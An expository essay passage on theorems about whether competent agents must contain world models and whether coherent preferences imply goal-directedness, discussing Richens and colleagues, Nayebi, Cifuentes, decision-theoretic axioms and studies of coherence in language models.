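If the computational account is right, people's scores on the two-step task should predict how they respond to devaluation. De Wit and colleagues describe three studies that tested this. People with higher model-based scores adjusted more when an outcome lost its value, but model-free scores were unrelated to performance on the devaluation tests. These results support using model-based choice as a measure of goal-directed control, at least in people, but give no reason to think that model-free scores measure habits. The devaluation test can't show by itself whether they do, because a person who keeps pressing could have a strong habit or weak goal-directed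 control.

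## Does competence require a world model?

By Dickinson and Balleine's definition, a goal-directed rat must know what its lever press causes. Other researchers have tried to prove from an agent's performance alone that it needs a world model. In 1991, however, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an intelligent agent can keep looking and reacting instead of storing a representation of its surroundings, because the world is its own best model.

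### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does for a room.

Richens, Abel and colleagues explain in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that Conant and Ashby's theorem shows much less than its slogan suggests. In the theorem, a good regulator is one that makes the system's condition as predictable as possible by minimising the entropy of that condition. Under several strong assumptions, such a regulator must have a deterministic policy, so it always responds to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby interpreted this pairing of states with actions as a model of the system.

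But the action can be the same for every state. Suppose a gate is sometimes open at dusk and sometimes shut, and a watchman has a button that shuts it. If he presses the button every evening, the gate is shut every night, which is perfectly predictable. His policy is deterministic, so it counts as a model of the gate, but a timer could follow it, and so could a watchman who never looked at the gate or knew what the button does.

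### An agent with many goals

Richens and colleagues begin with a more demanding kind of competence. Their agent must be able to pursue any of a large family of goals, many of which take a long series of steps.

The agent's environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. The probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, written *P(s′ | s, a)*, never changes. The agent has at least two actions. It can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent.

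The simplest goals are to reach some state or take some action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of these to achieve in order, and its depth *n* is the length of the list. For a cleaning robot, going to the kitchen, then the living room and then its charger is a goal of depth 3. Goals can also contain alternatives. A maintenance robot's goal might be to either repair a machine or fetch an engineer.

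The agent's policy takes a goal and the history so far and gives an action. Its failure rate *δ* compares it with the best possible policy for each goal:

*probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible probability of success*

An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve every goal of depth *n* or less at least 90 per cent as often as the best policy would. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. The agent doesn't have to meet any other condition, such as being trained in a particular way or having consistent preferences.

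### Reading probabilities from choices

If the maintenance robot is competent and goes to fetch the engineer, we can infer from its choice that attempting the repair is probably not much more likely to succeed than fetching the engineer. Richens and colleagues make this inference exact by giving the agent goals designed to show what it treats as likely.

Suppose a robot tries to drive up a slippery ramp. Each time, it reaches the top with probability *P* and otherwise slides back to the foot. An investigator who can't see the ramp wants to infer *P* from the robot's policy. She gives the robot a goal that can be met in two ways. Either it sounds its horn and then makes ten attempts at the ramp, of which at most *k* succeed, or it flashes its lamp and then makes ten attempts, of which more than *k* succeed. The robot's first action commits it to one alternative, and it can't control how many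 attempts succeed, so the best it can do is choose the more likely alternative.

If *P* is 0.3, the chances are:

| *k* | At most *k* successes in 10 | More than *k* successes in 10 | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Lamp |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Lamp |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Horn |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Horn |

The investigator asks about each value of *k* in turn and notes where the robot switches from the lamp to the horn. An optimal robot switches at the median number of successes, which is 3 here. It would switch there only if *P* were between about 0.26 and 0.35. The investigator needs only the robot's first action for each *k*, so she never has to watch it drive.

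A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 would have to make the same choices in this table. If it sounded its horn when *k* was 2, it would succeed at most 38 per cent of the time, but the standard requires at least 56 per cent. If the two alternatives had chances of 48 and 52 per cent, however, it could choose either and still meet the standard. A higher failure rate therefore makes the switching point less exact, while more attempts make it more exact because the proportion of successes varies less in a longer series.

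Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for driving from the foot of the ramp and one for the result. The horn or lamp adds one more. A goal with *N* attempts therefore has a depth *n* of 2*N* + 1. Richens and colleagues prove that the investigator's estimate *P̂* satisfies:

*|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )*

The same method works for every combination of state, action and next state, so it recovers the whole transition function. For a probability of 0.5, the greatest possible errors are:

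| Depth *n* | Attempts | Error if *δ* = 0.1 | Error if *δ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 50 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.024 | 0.071 |
| 10,001 | 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.022 |

Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must contain an accurate model if it keeps up that rate on long enough goals. When the failure rate is small and the goals are long, the model's error shrinks faster than this formula implies, roughly as *δ/√n* plus a term proportional to 1/*n*.

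The model can still omit rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the depth is 1,001 and the failure rate is 0.1, the formula allows an error of 0.0015, which is larger than the probability, so the estimate could be zero. An agent can therefore be very competent by this standard and have learned nothing about an accident that happens once in a thousand attempts.

### Agents with only immediate goals

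The result doesn't extend to agents whose goals concern only the next state. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such goals puts no limit on any transition probability.

Imagine a robot with two buttons, each of which may or may not light a lamp. If the robot always presses the left button when its goal is to light the lamp, and that choice is always optimal, the left button must be at least as likely to work as the right one. But both might work 90 per cent of the time, or both 1 per cent of the time, since either choice would then be optimal. The robot only needs to know which button is at least as good, so we can't infer from its choice how likely either one is to work. The watchman is in a similar position, because he cares only about what the gate does next.

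Longer goals matter because they let the agent weigh one outcome against another. The robot on the ramp has to compare the chance of at most three successes with the chance of more than three, and it can't do this reliably for every cutoff *k* unless its choices depend on the actual value of *P*.

This also makes the theorem less surprising. The designed goals are almost direct questions about *P*, so an agent that handles them all well almost has to contain the answers. Some also require the agent to succeed at something no more than three times out of ten, which people rarely ask of robots. The proof needs only a small part of the full family of goals, and Richens and colleagues think that many other sets of simple tasks would also work, but they haven't yet identified one that resembles the work people actually give to machines.

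### The experiment

The standard of competence is also strict. If an agent always fails at even one goal that could be achieved, its failure rate is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues tested whether their method still works for such agents.

The experiment used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most five possible results. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. At every amount of training, the agents failed some goals completely.

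A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities quite well. With goals of up to 50 attempts, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained for 500 steps to 0.034 for those trained for 10,000. Raising the limit to 600 attempts reduced the error for the 10,000-step agents only slightly, to 0.031. Ten thousand random steps give an agent about 100 observations of each action in each state, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations is off by about 0.03 on average. So most of the remaining error probably came from what the agents had learned rather than from the recovery method.

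The agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its training and planned with those estimates, although the recovery method had access only to its choices. The experiment shows that the method can find an existing model, even in an agent that falls far short of the theorem's standard, but not that an agent without a built-in model would acquire one.

### Environment, goal and policy

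Richens and colleagues present their result as one of three related problems involving an environment, a goal and a policy. In each problem, we try to work out one of these from the other two.

Planning means working out a policy from the environment and the goal. A courier who knows the streets and the address can choose a route. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the environment and the policy. Someone who knows the streets and sees which way the courier turns can guess where she is going. With the new theorem, we can infer the environment from the goal and the policy. If we know a good courier is going to the station and she turns away from the shortest road on the map, that road is probably closed.

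One observation of an agent's behaviour is rarely enough to determine its goal or its environment. A courier who takes the High Street could be delivering to the bank or to the shop next door. An investigator has to know what the agent would do in several environments to determine its goal fully, and what it would do given each of several goals to determine the environment fully.

The triangle also explains why Newell's principle of rationality is hard to test, because an observer who has only the agent's behaviour has to infer two corners from one. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem because the investigator sets the goals and measures success directly. She can also compare the recovered model with the real environment, so she can identify competence and the world model separately. A representation theorem, by contrast, fits beliefs and desires to any sufficiently consistent choices,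 whether or not the beliefs are true.

### Causes

Richens and Everitt had proved a related result in 2024. An agent that continues to do well after a sufficiently wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, which represents what causes what.

Adapting to changes in an environment requires more knowledge than pursuing many goals in a fixed one. Suppose the temperature of a room and the reading on its thermometer always change together. An agent can achieve any goal there if it knows how each of its actions changes the pair. It doesn't need to know which one causes the other, because the transition probabilities are the same either way. But if someone holds a match to the thermometer, the agent needs to know that the temperature causes the reading to predict that the reading will rise without the rest of the room getting warmer.

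*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) points out that an agent can know every transition probability without knowing what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose two drugs each cure half of all patients. They might cure the same half or opposite halves. A doctor who gives a patient the first drug and sees him recover can't tell from the cure rates whether the second would have cured him too.

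### Average performance

Nayebi replaces the strict standard of competence with an average one, based on regret, the proportion by which an agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. Nayebi also allows the agent to choose between actions at random, as many trained systems do.

The proof treats each goal as a bet between two alternatives whose chances add up to 1. If *w* is the probability that the agent chooses the worse alternative, and *m* is the amount by which the better one's chance exceeds one half, then:

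*regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)*

If the chances are 70 and 30 per cent, *m* is 0.2, and an agent with a regret of at most 0.05 can choose wrongly no more than about 9 per cent of the time. If the chances are 51 and 49 per cent, even an agent that always chooses wrongly has a regret of only 0.04. An agent with low regret must therefore usually choose correctly when the difference is large, but not when it is small. This is still enough to locate the switching point approximately.

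The weaker assumption gives a weaker guarantee. Nayebi's limit on the average error has one main term that shrinks as the number of attempts grows and another that depends only on the average regret. With an average regret of 0.05, the limit never falls below 0.05, however long the goals are. This seems right, because an agent can do well on average while being completely wrong about a few transitions. Nayebi's theorem is probably the more useful one for finding out whether a real system contains a world model, since no one can check a system's performance on every goal.

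*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) keeps the strict standard but allows random choices, provided the failure rate is below one half. The limit matters because an agent that flips a coin between two alternatives will achieve at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its choices reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent chooses deterministically. The investigator asks the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures, instead of counting successes in a long series. Suppose the agent prefers three failures in a row to one success, but prefers one success to four failures. If it is optimal, *P* is at most (1 − *P*)³ and at least (1 − *P*)⁴, so *P* lies between about 0.28 and 0.32. The error shrinks faster as the goals get longer, roughly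 as log *n* divided by *n*.

### Hidden states

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent always knows which state it is in. They leave open what an agent without this knowledge must learn, and the two later papers give answers that seem at first to conflict.

Cifuentes proves that the investigator can recover the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to the agent. A blind robot at the ramp will eventually make its ten attempts without knowing it, if it moves at random for long enough. But it still has to choose the horn or the lamp at the start, and it can choose well for every *k* only if its choices reflect the true value of *P*.

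The result depends on two features of the set-up. First, the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world. For example, if a blind robot's observations never change, knowing more about the ramp makes no difference to how well it does at a goal about those observations. Second, the agent has unlimited time. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less.

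Nayebi states goals in terms of observations. The agent bets on whether a sequence of actions will lead to certain observations, such as whether it will see a door after going forward twice and turning left. Different hidden worlds can produce exactly the same observations, so an investigator can't always recover the real transition probabilities. But low regret does require a memory that distinguishes histories with sufficiently different predictions. For example, one history might suggest that a robot will see a door round the corner, and another that it will see a wall. If the robot's tests include a bet on which it will see, its memory must differ between the two histories.

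So the two results are compatible, because what an agent has to know depends on its goals, and goals about the real states require more knowledge than goals about appearances.

### What an agent must remember

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study an agent that can see where it is but doesn't know which of several sets of rules is in force. They prove that if the agent does nearly as well as possible under two sets of rules that require different actions in the same place, its memory on reaching that place must usually differ between the two.

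They tested this in a small maze called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent's goal is to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In some episodes the "up" and "down" actions are swapped, which the agent can discover only by trying one of them. Any agent that picks an arm without knowing the rules will succeed half the time.

Yamin and colleagues then trained small models to predict two things from each agent's internal activity at the fork. The first was whether the actions were swapped, on visits after the agent had tried an arm. The second was where the agent's next action would take it. For the second, they compared the models' errors with those of a baseline that always guesses the most common next position.

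| Agent | Success | Accuracy on whether actions were swapped | Error on next position | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Remembers a window of three steps | 88% | 97% | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent network, sees positions | 75% | 97% | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent network, sees positions and actions | 78% | 100% | 0.28 | 0.48 |

Nobody could read the rules from any of these agents on the first visit to the fork, because nothing in the corridor reveals them. The agent without memory did worse than guessing because it often ran out of time at the fork before choosing a path.

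The results support the theorem about memory. But remembering that the actions are swapped takes only one bit, which is much less than a world model. To show that an investigator can also recover the local transition probabilities, Yamin and colleagues further assume that the memory contains enough information to predict how well each action would do on a set of one-step test goals. This is close to assuming that the agent can predict the next state.

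The table doesn't show a simple relation between success and a recoverable model, either. The agent with the three-step window succeeded most often, but its activity revealed less about the next position than the activity of the less successful recurrent networks did. This may be partly chance, since each agent had only eight training runs. Another recurrent network succeeded only 78 per cent of the time even though Yamin and colleagues gave it the rules, so some of its failures must have come from training difficulties, not a lack of information.

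### Having a model and using it

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows only that a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

Suppose an engineer works out the best action for every goal and every history and writes them in an enormous table. A robot that looks up each action in the table meets the theorem's standard perfectly, and an investigator could recover the transition probabilities from its choices. But the robot doesn't plan, because the engineer did the planning beforehand. The information about the world is spread across millions of entries, and no entry contains a prediction.

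In practice nobody could build the table. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has up to 2 × 10²¹ ten-step histories. An agent of reasonable size has to produce its actions without storing a table that large, and computing them from a model as needed is an obvious candidate. But the theorem doesn't limit the agent's size, so it can't establish that the agent uses a model.

The same gap limits what we can conclude about model-free learning. Richens and colleagues argue that there is no model-free path to general agents. Their theorem implies that the policy of any such agent must contain the information in a world model, but it doesn't rule out model-free training, which might put that information there. Brooks could also accept the theorem and still deny that an agent needs to consult an explicit representation before acting.

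Experiments on overtrained rats suggest that the distinction between having information and using it matters in real agents. The rats kept pressing a lever for food that had lost its value, although they still knew what the lever produced. They would not meet the theorem's standard of general competence, but the theorem gives no reason to think that a competent agent must use its knowledge in any particular way.

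Agents can also be competent at a narrower task without an accurate model. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and co-authors described a network that gave valid taxi routes, although the street map implied by its answers was incoherent. A network can give good directions for familiar journeys if the errors in its map seldom affect them. The finding contradicts the slogan that competence requires a world model, but not the theorem, which concerns agents that can handle every goal up to a certain depth, including goals that would expose each of those errors. Valid routes alone are therefore not enough to infer a world model, because the inference also depends on how varied the successes were.

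### The agent-like structure problem

Some AI safety researchers want a stronger theorem about what is inside a competent system, not just what an investigator can infer from its choices. They ask whether any system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very likely contains a world model and a search process that uses it. This question, which they call the agent-like structure problem, remains open.

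The word "robustly" matters because several simple objects have large effects far away. A nuclear bomb changes everything around it without modelling anything. But it leaves its surroundings in one of a vast number of disordered states rather than a small range, and it does the same thing wherever it explodes. A virus can make a whole population cough, but only until people become immune or develop a vaccine, unless it evolves. A thermostat keeps a room at 18 degrees, but not if a determined opponent uses every available means to cool it.

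Another proposed counterexample is a computer program that waits a day and then uses an unknown software flaw to take over machines across the internet. It works only until someone repairs the flaw. Defenders of the conjecture add that such a program is very unlikely to arise by chance, and that the person who wrote it had a world model. Critics reply that a person is an even less likely arrangement of atoms than the program, so improbability can't be a reason to exclude the program but not the person.

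Natural selection is a harder case. Over many generations a species can spread across a continent, adapt to each new place and change it. This process is slow but robust, and it is unclear what would count as its world model or its search. The animals' genes could be said to contain information about their surroundings, and reproduction to test alternatives, but this stretches both terms considerably. If defenders of the conjecture accept these stretched meanings whenever they need them, it will have no exceptions only because it rules nothing out.

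A further objection is that a system may have to model and plan but doesn't have to do them separately. Suppose a program has a single plan and repeatedly improves it. At each step it generates a few possible models of the world, adjusts the plan to work better in them, and then discards the models. Given enough time, it should arrive at the same plan as a program that first builds the best model it can and then searches for a plan. But an engineer who examined its memory would never find a model that represented everything it had learned. The first program would generally need more computation, so the conjecture might still hold for systems that have to be efficient, though no one has proved that the most efficient program would keep its model and its search separate.

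## Do coherent preferences amount to having goals?

Decision theorists start from an agent's preferences instead of its success, and they have proved that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences chooses as though it were maximising some quantity. Some AI researchers have inferred from this that any highly capable agent will pursue goals. The proofs are sound, but the inference needs a further assumption about what the agent's preferences are about.

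### What the theorems prove

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each of several outcomes with a known probability. The preferences must satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
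- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 10 per cent chance of A to a 10 per cent chance of B, as long as the other 90 per cent is the same in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.

If the axioms hold, we can give each outcome *o* a number *u(o)*, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

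*U(L)* = sum over all outcomes of *P(o)* × *u(o)*

Suppose a man would rather spend Saturday at the seaside than in his garden, and in his garden than at the dentist. The scale is arbitrary, so we can give the seaside a utility of 1 and the dentist 0. If he finds the garden as good as a 70 per cent chance of the seaside and a 30 per cent chance of the dentist, its utility is 0.7. We can now predict choices he hasn't made. An even chance of the garden or the dentist has an expected utility of 0.35, so he should prefer it to a 30 per cent chance of the seaside and a 70 per cent chance of the dentist.

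The man doesn't have to do these sums. His utilities summarise his preferences, so they don't explain why he dislikes the dentist.

In 1954 Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem without assuming known probabilities. Someone who would rather win £10 if it rains tomorrow than if a fair coin lands heads is presumably more than 50 per cent confident of rain. Savage's axioms ensure that an agent's preferences contain enough comparisons like this to determine its credences as well as its utilities.

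People can break these axioms, and the usual argument against doing so is the money pump. Suppose a collector prefers a landscape to a portrait, the portrait to a still life, and the still life to the landscape. She will always pay £1 to exchange a picture for one she prefers. She starts with the landscape and pays a dealer to exchange it for the still life, then the still life for the portrait, then the portrait for the landscape. She now has the picture she started with and £3 less. No utility function fits her preferences, because the landscape's utility would have to be greater than itself.

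The collector could reply that she liked every exchange and that £3 was a fair price for three improvements. To show that she made a mistake, we have to assume that she cares only about which picture and how much money she ends up with, not how she got there.

### A utility function for a twitching robot

AI Impacts, a research organisation, sets out the argument from coherence to goals in steps. Advanced AI will be fairly coherent, at least until more coherence isn't worth the effort. A coherent agent maximises expected utility, which means it pursues whatever has the higher utility as a goal. If such an agent is more competent than people and its goals differ from theirs, people are in danger.

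In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that maximising expected utility doesn't imply having a goal, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Imagine a robot whose motors follow a long list of random numbers, so that it just twitches. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the robot's next action. We can define:

*U(h, a)* = 1 if the robot's list produces *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise

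The robot scores 100 points over 100 steps, and any other behaviour would score less. So it is a perfect utility maximiser, though nobody would say it was trying to achieve anything. Grace (2021) makes the same argument with a creature that twitches on the ground.

The definition needs adjusting if the robot can come to a stop. Suppose its hundredth twitch takes it off the edge of a table and breaks it. If it did something else at that step, it would lose one point but could go on to collect many more. We can prevent this by giving it no more points after it first departs from the list.

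The random robot and a robot whose goal was to twitch as often as possible would both maximise a utility function, but only the second would pursue an outcome. It would keep away from the edge of the table and might stockpile batteries. The random robot does neither, except by accident.

We can defend the collector with the same construction. If she prefers histories in which she goes round the circle to ones in which she keeps her money, her preferences are transitive and the dealer is selling her what she wants. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts more generally that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent might rate that history above all others.

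Richens and colleagues make a related point about beliefs. We may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that chooses every action at random. For example, we could say it believes that all its actions have the same effects, which makes every choice equally good. But an agent doesn't have to learn anything about the world to act at random, so the beliefs that a representation theorem assigns to an agent may not reflect anything it has learned. Richens and colleagues' own method does give information about what an agent has learned, because it recovers an environment's true dynamics from a competent policy.

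They also describe a version of their method that recovers the agent's own view of the world, true or false. It assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible by the standards of its own world model. This assumption is weaker than Savage's, since the investigator needs only the agent's chosen action in each case, not a complete ranking of the alternatives. But the method also assumes that the agent has a world model and pursues the goals it is given, so it can't show that an agent has a world model or goals.

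Shah thought people would probably build advanced AI systems that are goal-directed, but he regarded this as a prediction about people and their methods that didn't follow from a theorem. He pointed out that in a world without uncertainty, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require little more than transitive preferences. If AI would still be dangerous in such a world, the danger must come from what it prefers, which transitivity doesn't determine.

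### Restricting what counts as an outcome

One reply is to disallow utility functions like the robot's. If utility can depend only on the final state, the collector can't care about the route, and going round in a circle is a mistake again.

*Coherence of Caches and Agents*, an online post, shows what coherence requires under this restriction. A player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it using four operations, such as adding 2 or subtracting 1. Only the final number earns points. Suppose she holds 23 and the four operations would turn it into 22, 23, 25 or 70. The value of holding 23 now must equal the highest value that any of those four numbers will have on the next turn.

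This condition, an example of a Bellman equation, is the same whatever the final numbers are worth. We can therefore use it to test a player's coherence without knowing what she wants. If her values violate it, she isn't maximising any function of the final number.

The test stops working once utility can depend on what happens along the way. Suppose the player values holding 23 at 50 points, but values the best of the four next numbers at only 40. Her values are incoherent if only the final number counts, but they become coherent if holding 23 on this turn is itself worth 10 points to her. We can make any set of values coherent by adding rewards of this kind.

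Even with the restriction, circular choices don't always rule out a goal. An agent that swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie might be indifferent between the three and care about something else. Circular choices rule out a goal only when they include so many different things that an agent indifferent to all of them would have nothing left to pursue.

A commenter on the post adds that the test also depends on the environment. If every choice led to a state that no other choice could lead to, any fixed way of choosing would be coherent. Strictly speaking, real life is like this. When the collector gets her landscape back, she is older and remembers owning the other two pictures, so she isn't in the state she started from. To call her incoherent, we have to ignore such differences, and the theorems give no rule for which ones to ignore.

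We could ignore any difference between outcomes that no person or animal would care about and no training process would reward or penalise. Two random sequences of twitches would then count as the same outcome, and no utility function could favour the robot's own sequence. But the robot could still be maximising a utility function that was indifferent between all outcomes, so we would also have to exclude excessive indifference. Whether the robot counted as having goals would then depend mostly on our assumptions about which preferences are sensible.

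The restriction also excludes some ordinary goals. A novelist might want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. The final state of the world might contain no record of whether this happened, so her goal concerns the whole period. Another commenter on the post mentions someone who wants to get out of debt while acting honourably throughout. Both are clearly goals, and the axioms allow them.

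*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that every object maximises some utility function, but argues that if you have good reason to model something as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you. We can't write down the twitching robot's utility function without its list of random numbers, and that list alone predicts every twitch. For a chess program, "it is trying to win" is a short description that helps predict moves in positions we have never seen. I think this is the most promising of the replies, but it relies on how simple and useful a description is, which coherence doesn't determine. Some measures of goal-directedness start from a similar idea.

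### Pressure from training

Defenders of coherence arguments also appeal to how agents are formed. Training that rewards good results will penalise strategies that go round in circles and waste resources. Natural selection presumably did the same to animals that spent their energy on circular choices. A preference for one particular sequence of twitches might be logically possible, but it wouldn't survive much of such training.

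This is a better argument, and Grace accordingly describes coherence arguments as implying a force for goal-directed behaviour. But the argument depends on training rewarding outcomes, which is true of many systems because their developers want results. If developers instead rewarded a system for following a procedure regardless of the outcome, the same pressure could make it coherent about the procedure.

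We can make this sort of argument more precise by considering resources. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares showed, roughly, that if extra resources would let an agent achieve strictly more utility, its best strategy will use them. More electricity wouldn't help the random robot follow its list, so the result doesn't apply to it. Alex Turner studied reward functions chosen at random and showed that, for most of them, the best policies of a sufficiently patient agent tend to keep many options open. The robot's utility function is therefore unusual. But developers don't choose reward functions at random, so we still need to know something about the ones they use.

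### Coherent preferences in language models

Whether more capable systems are more coherent remains an empirical question. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested this on 23 language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. Each prompt described two outcomes and asked the model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

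There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so the researchers asked about a selection, concentrating on pairs whose order was still unclear. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, then used the answers to estimate how likely the model was to choose each one. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome *x* varies around a mean *μ(x)* with a variance *σ²(x)*, and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is:

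*P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )*

Here *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher mean about 84 per cent of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices. Circular preferences were also rarer in models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular, compared with the quarter expected if a model answered every question by tossing a coin.

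Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models valued a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability. Some lotteries didn't state the probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely each is to win. For lotteries like this, the size of the gap between the lottery's utility and the weighted average had a correlation of −0.68 with MMLU scores, so more capable models tended to come closer to the average.

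This is good evidence that the answers are consistent, but consistent answers don't necessarily reflect values. A program that always chose the alphabetically first option would have no circular preferences, and a utility function would fit it perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. This suggests that the fitted utilities reflect more than a habit of answering "A" or "B", but the models only said what they would do, and didn't have to work towards an outcome or give anything up for it.

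Another of their results complicates the claim that coherence rises with capability. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum later, and found that larger models came closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly. People who discount this way can reverse their preferences as time passes. Suppose a man divides the value of a reward by 1 + 0.1*t*, where *t* is the delay in months. He prefers £110 in 14 months, which he values at about 45.8, to £100 in 12 months, which he values at about 45.5. A year later, the choice is between £100 now and £110 in two months. He now values them at 100 and about 92, so he changes his mind. A language model with the same discount curve would also change its mind if it faced the choice again later, so its preferences could be coherent at any one time but incoherent over time.

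Critics object that a model's preferences may shift with the wording of the question. Melanie Sclar and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can be sensitive even to the formatting of a prompt. Mazeika and colleagues dealt with the effect of option order by averaging over both orders. If a model always answers "A", it chooses each outcome half the time, and they count it as indifferent. That is a reasonable convention, but a critic could equally call the model inconsistent, since it chooses a different outcome when only the order of the options has changed.

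The same problem affects their most striking finding, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They note that the model may deny valuing one country's people over another's when asked outright, and they treat the pattern of forced choices as evidence of its hidden values. But the denial is also an answer to a question about its preferences, and it is unclear why the forced choices should count as evidence of its values and the denial shouldn't. The forced-choice format also doesn't let the model answer that the lives are equally valuable.

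### Incoherence as unpredictable error

A second group of researchers reached what looks like a contrary result. Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things on different occasions. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts. Bias is the error in the average answer, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

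*incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)*

If the correct answer to a question is 100, for example:

| Model's answers | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 or 120, equally often | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 1 |

Across the tasks and models tested, incoherence rose as models spent longer reasoning or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain part of this rise, but incoherence also rose when a model happened to reason for longer than it usually did on the same question. Giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence only modestly.

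Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were no more coherent than smaller models and sometimes less so. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that improves a solution step by step. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

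A model can be more incoherent in this sense and still be more accurate. If squared bias falls from 80 to 20 and variance from 20 to 10, total error falls from 100 to 30, while incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.33. Low incoherence also doesn't imply a goal. A model that always fails to carry the one when adding is perfectly coherent by this measure, but it doesn't have the goal of getting the wrong answer.

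The two studies use "coherence" for different things, so they don't contradict each other. Mazeika and colleagues measured whether a model's preferences between outcomes fit together, while Hägele and colleagues measured whether its mistakes repeat. A chess player can always prefer a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, yet make a different blunder in every game. The collector with circular tastes might make the same arithmetic mistake every time she adds up her bills. We therefore can't combine the studies into a single finding about whether coherence rises with capability, and neither measures how persistently a model pursues an outcome despite obstacles.

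### Coherence by definition

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, connect coherence to world models more directly, but mostly by definition. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions that it expects to reduce its uncertainty and bring about observations it prefers. Wilson and colleagues define rationality as coherent action that follows from a world model, and say it is "guaranteed given the agent's generative model", meaning its model of how its observations arise. They attribute strange behaviour to false beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions in the model, and never to the way the agent chooses. As with Newell's principle of rationality, no behaviour could count against the connection unless someone first identified the agent's beliefs and preferences by other means. Their worked example doesn't test the connection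 either. An agent in a small maze can go left or right, where it gets stuck with either cheese or a shock, or it can first visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Wilson and colleagues calculate the agent's empowerment, a measure of how much its actions can affect what it observes next. This is 1 bit at the start, 0 bits once the agent is stuck, and about 1.585 bits after it visits the cue, when its three actions have three distinguishable results. These numbers follow from the rules of the maze and the beliefs the researchers gave the agent, and measure control rather than coherence. When the calculation includes the agent's preferences, an agent that likes cheese always has zero empowerment, because it always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese.

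## Language models that know what actions do but fail to plan

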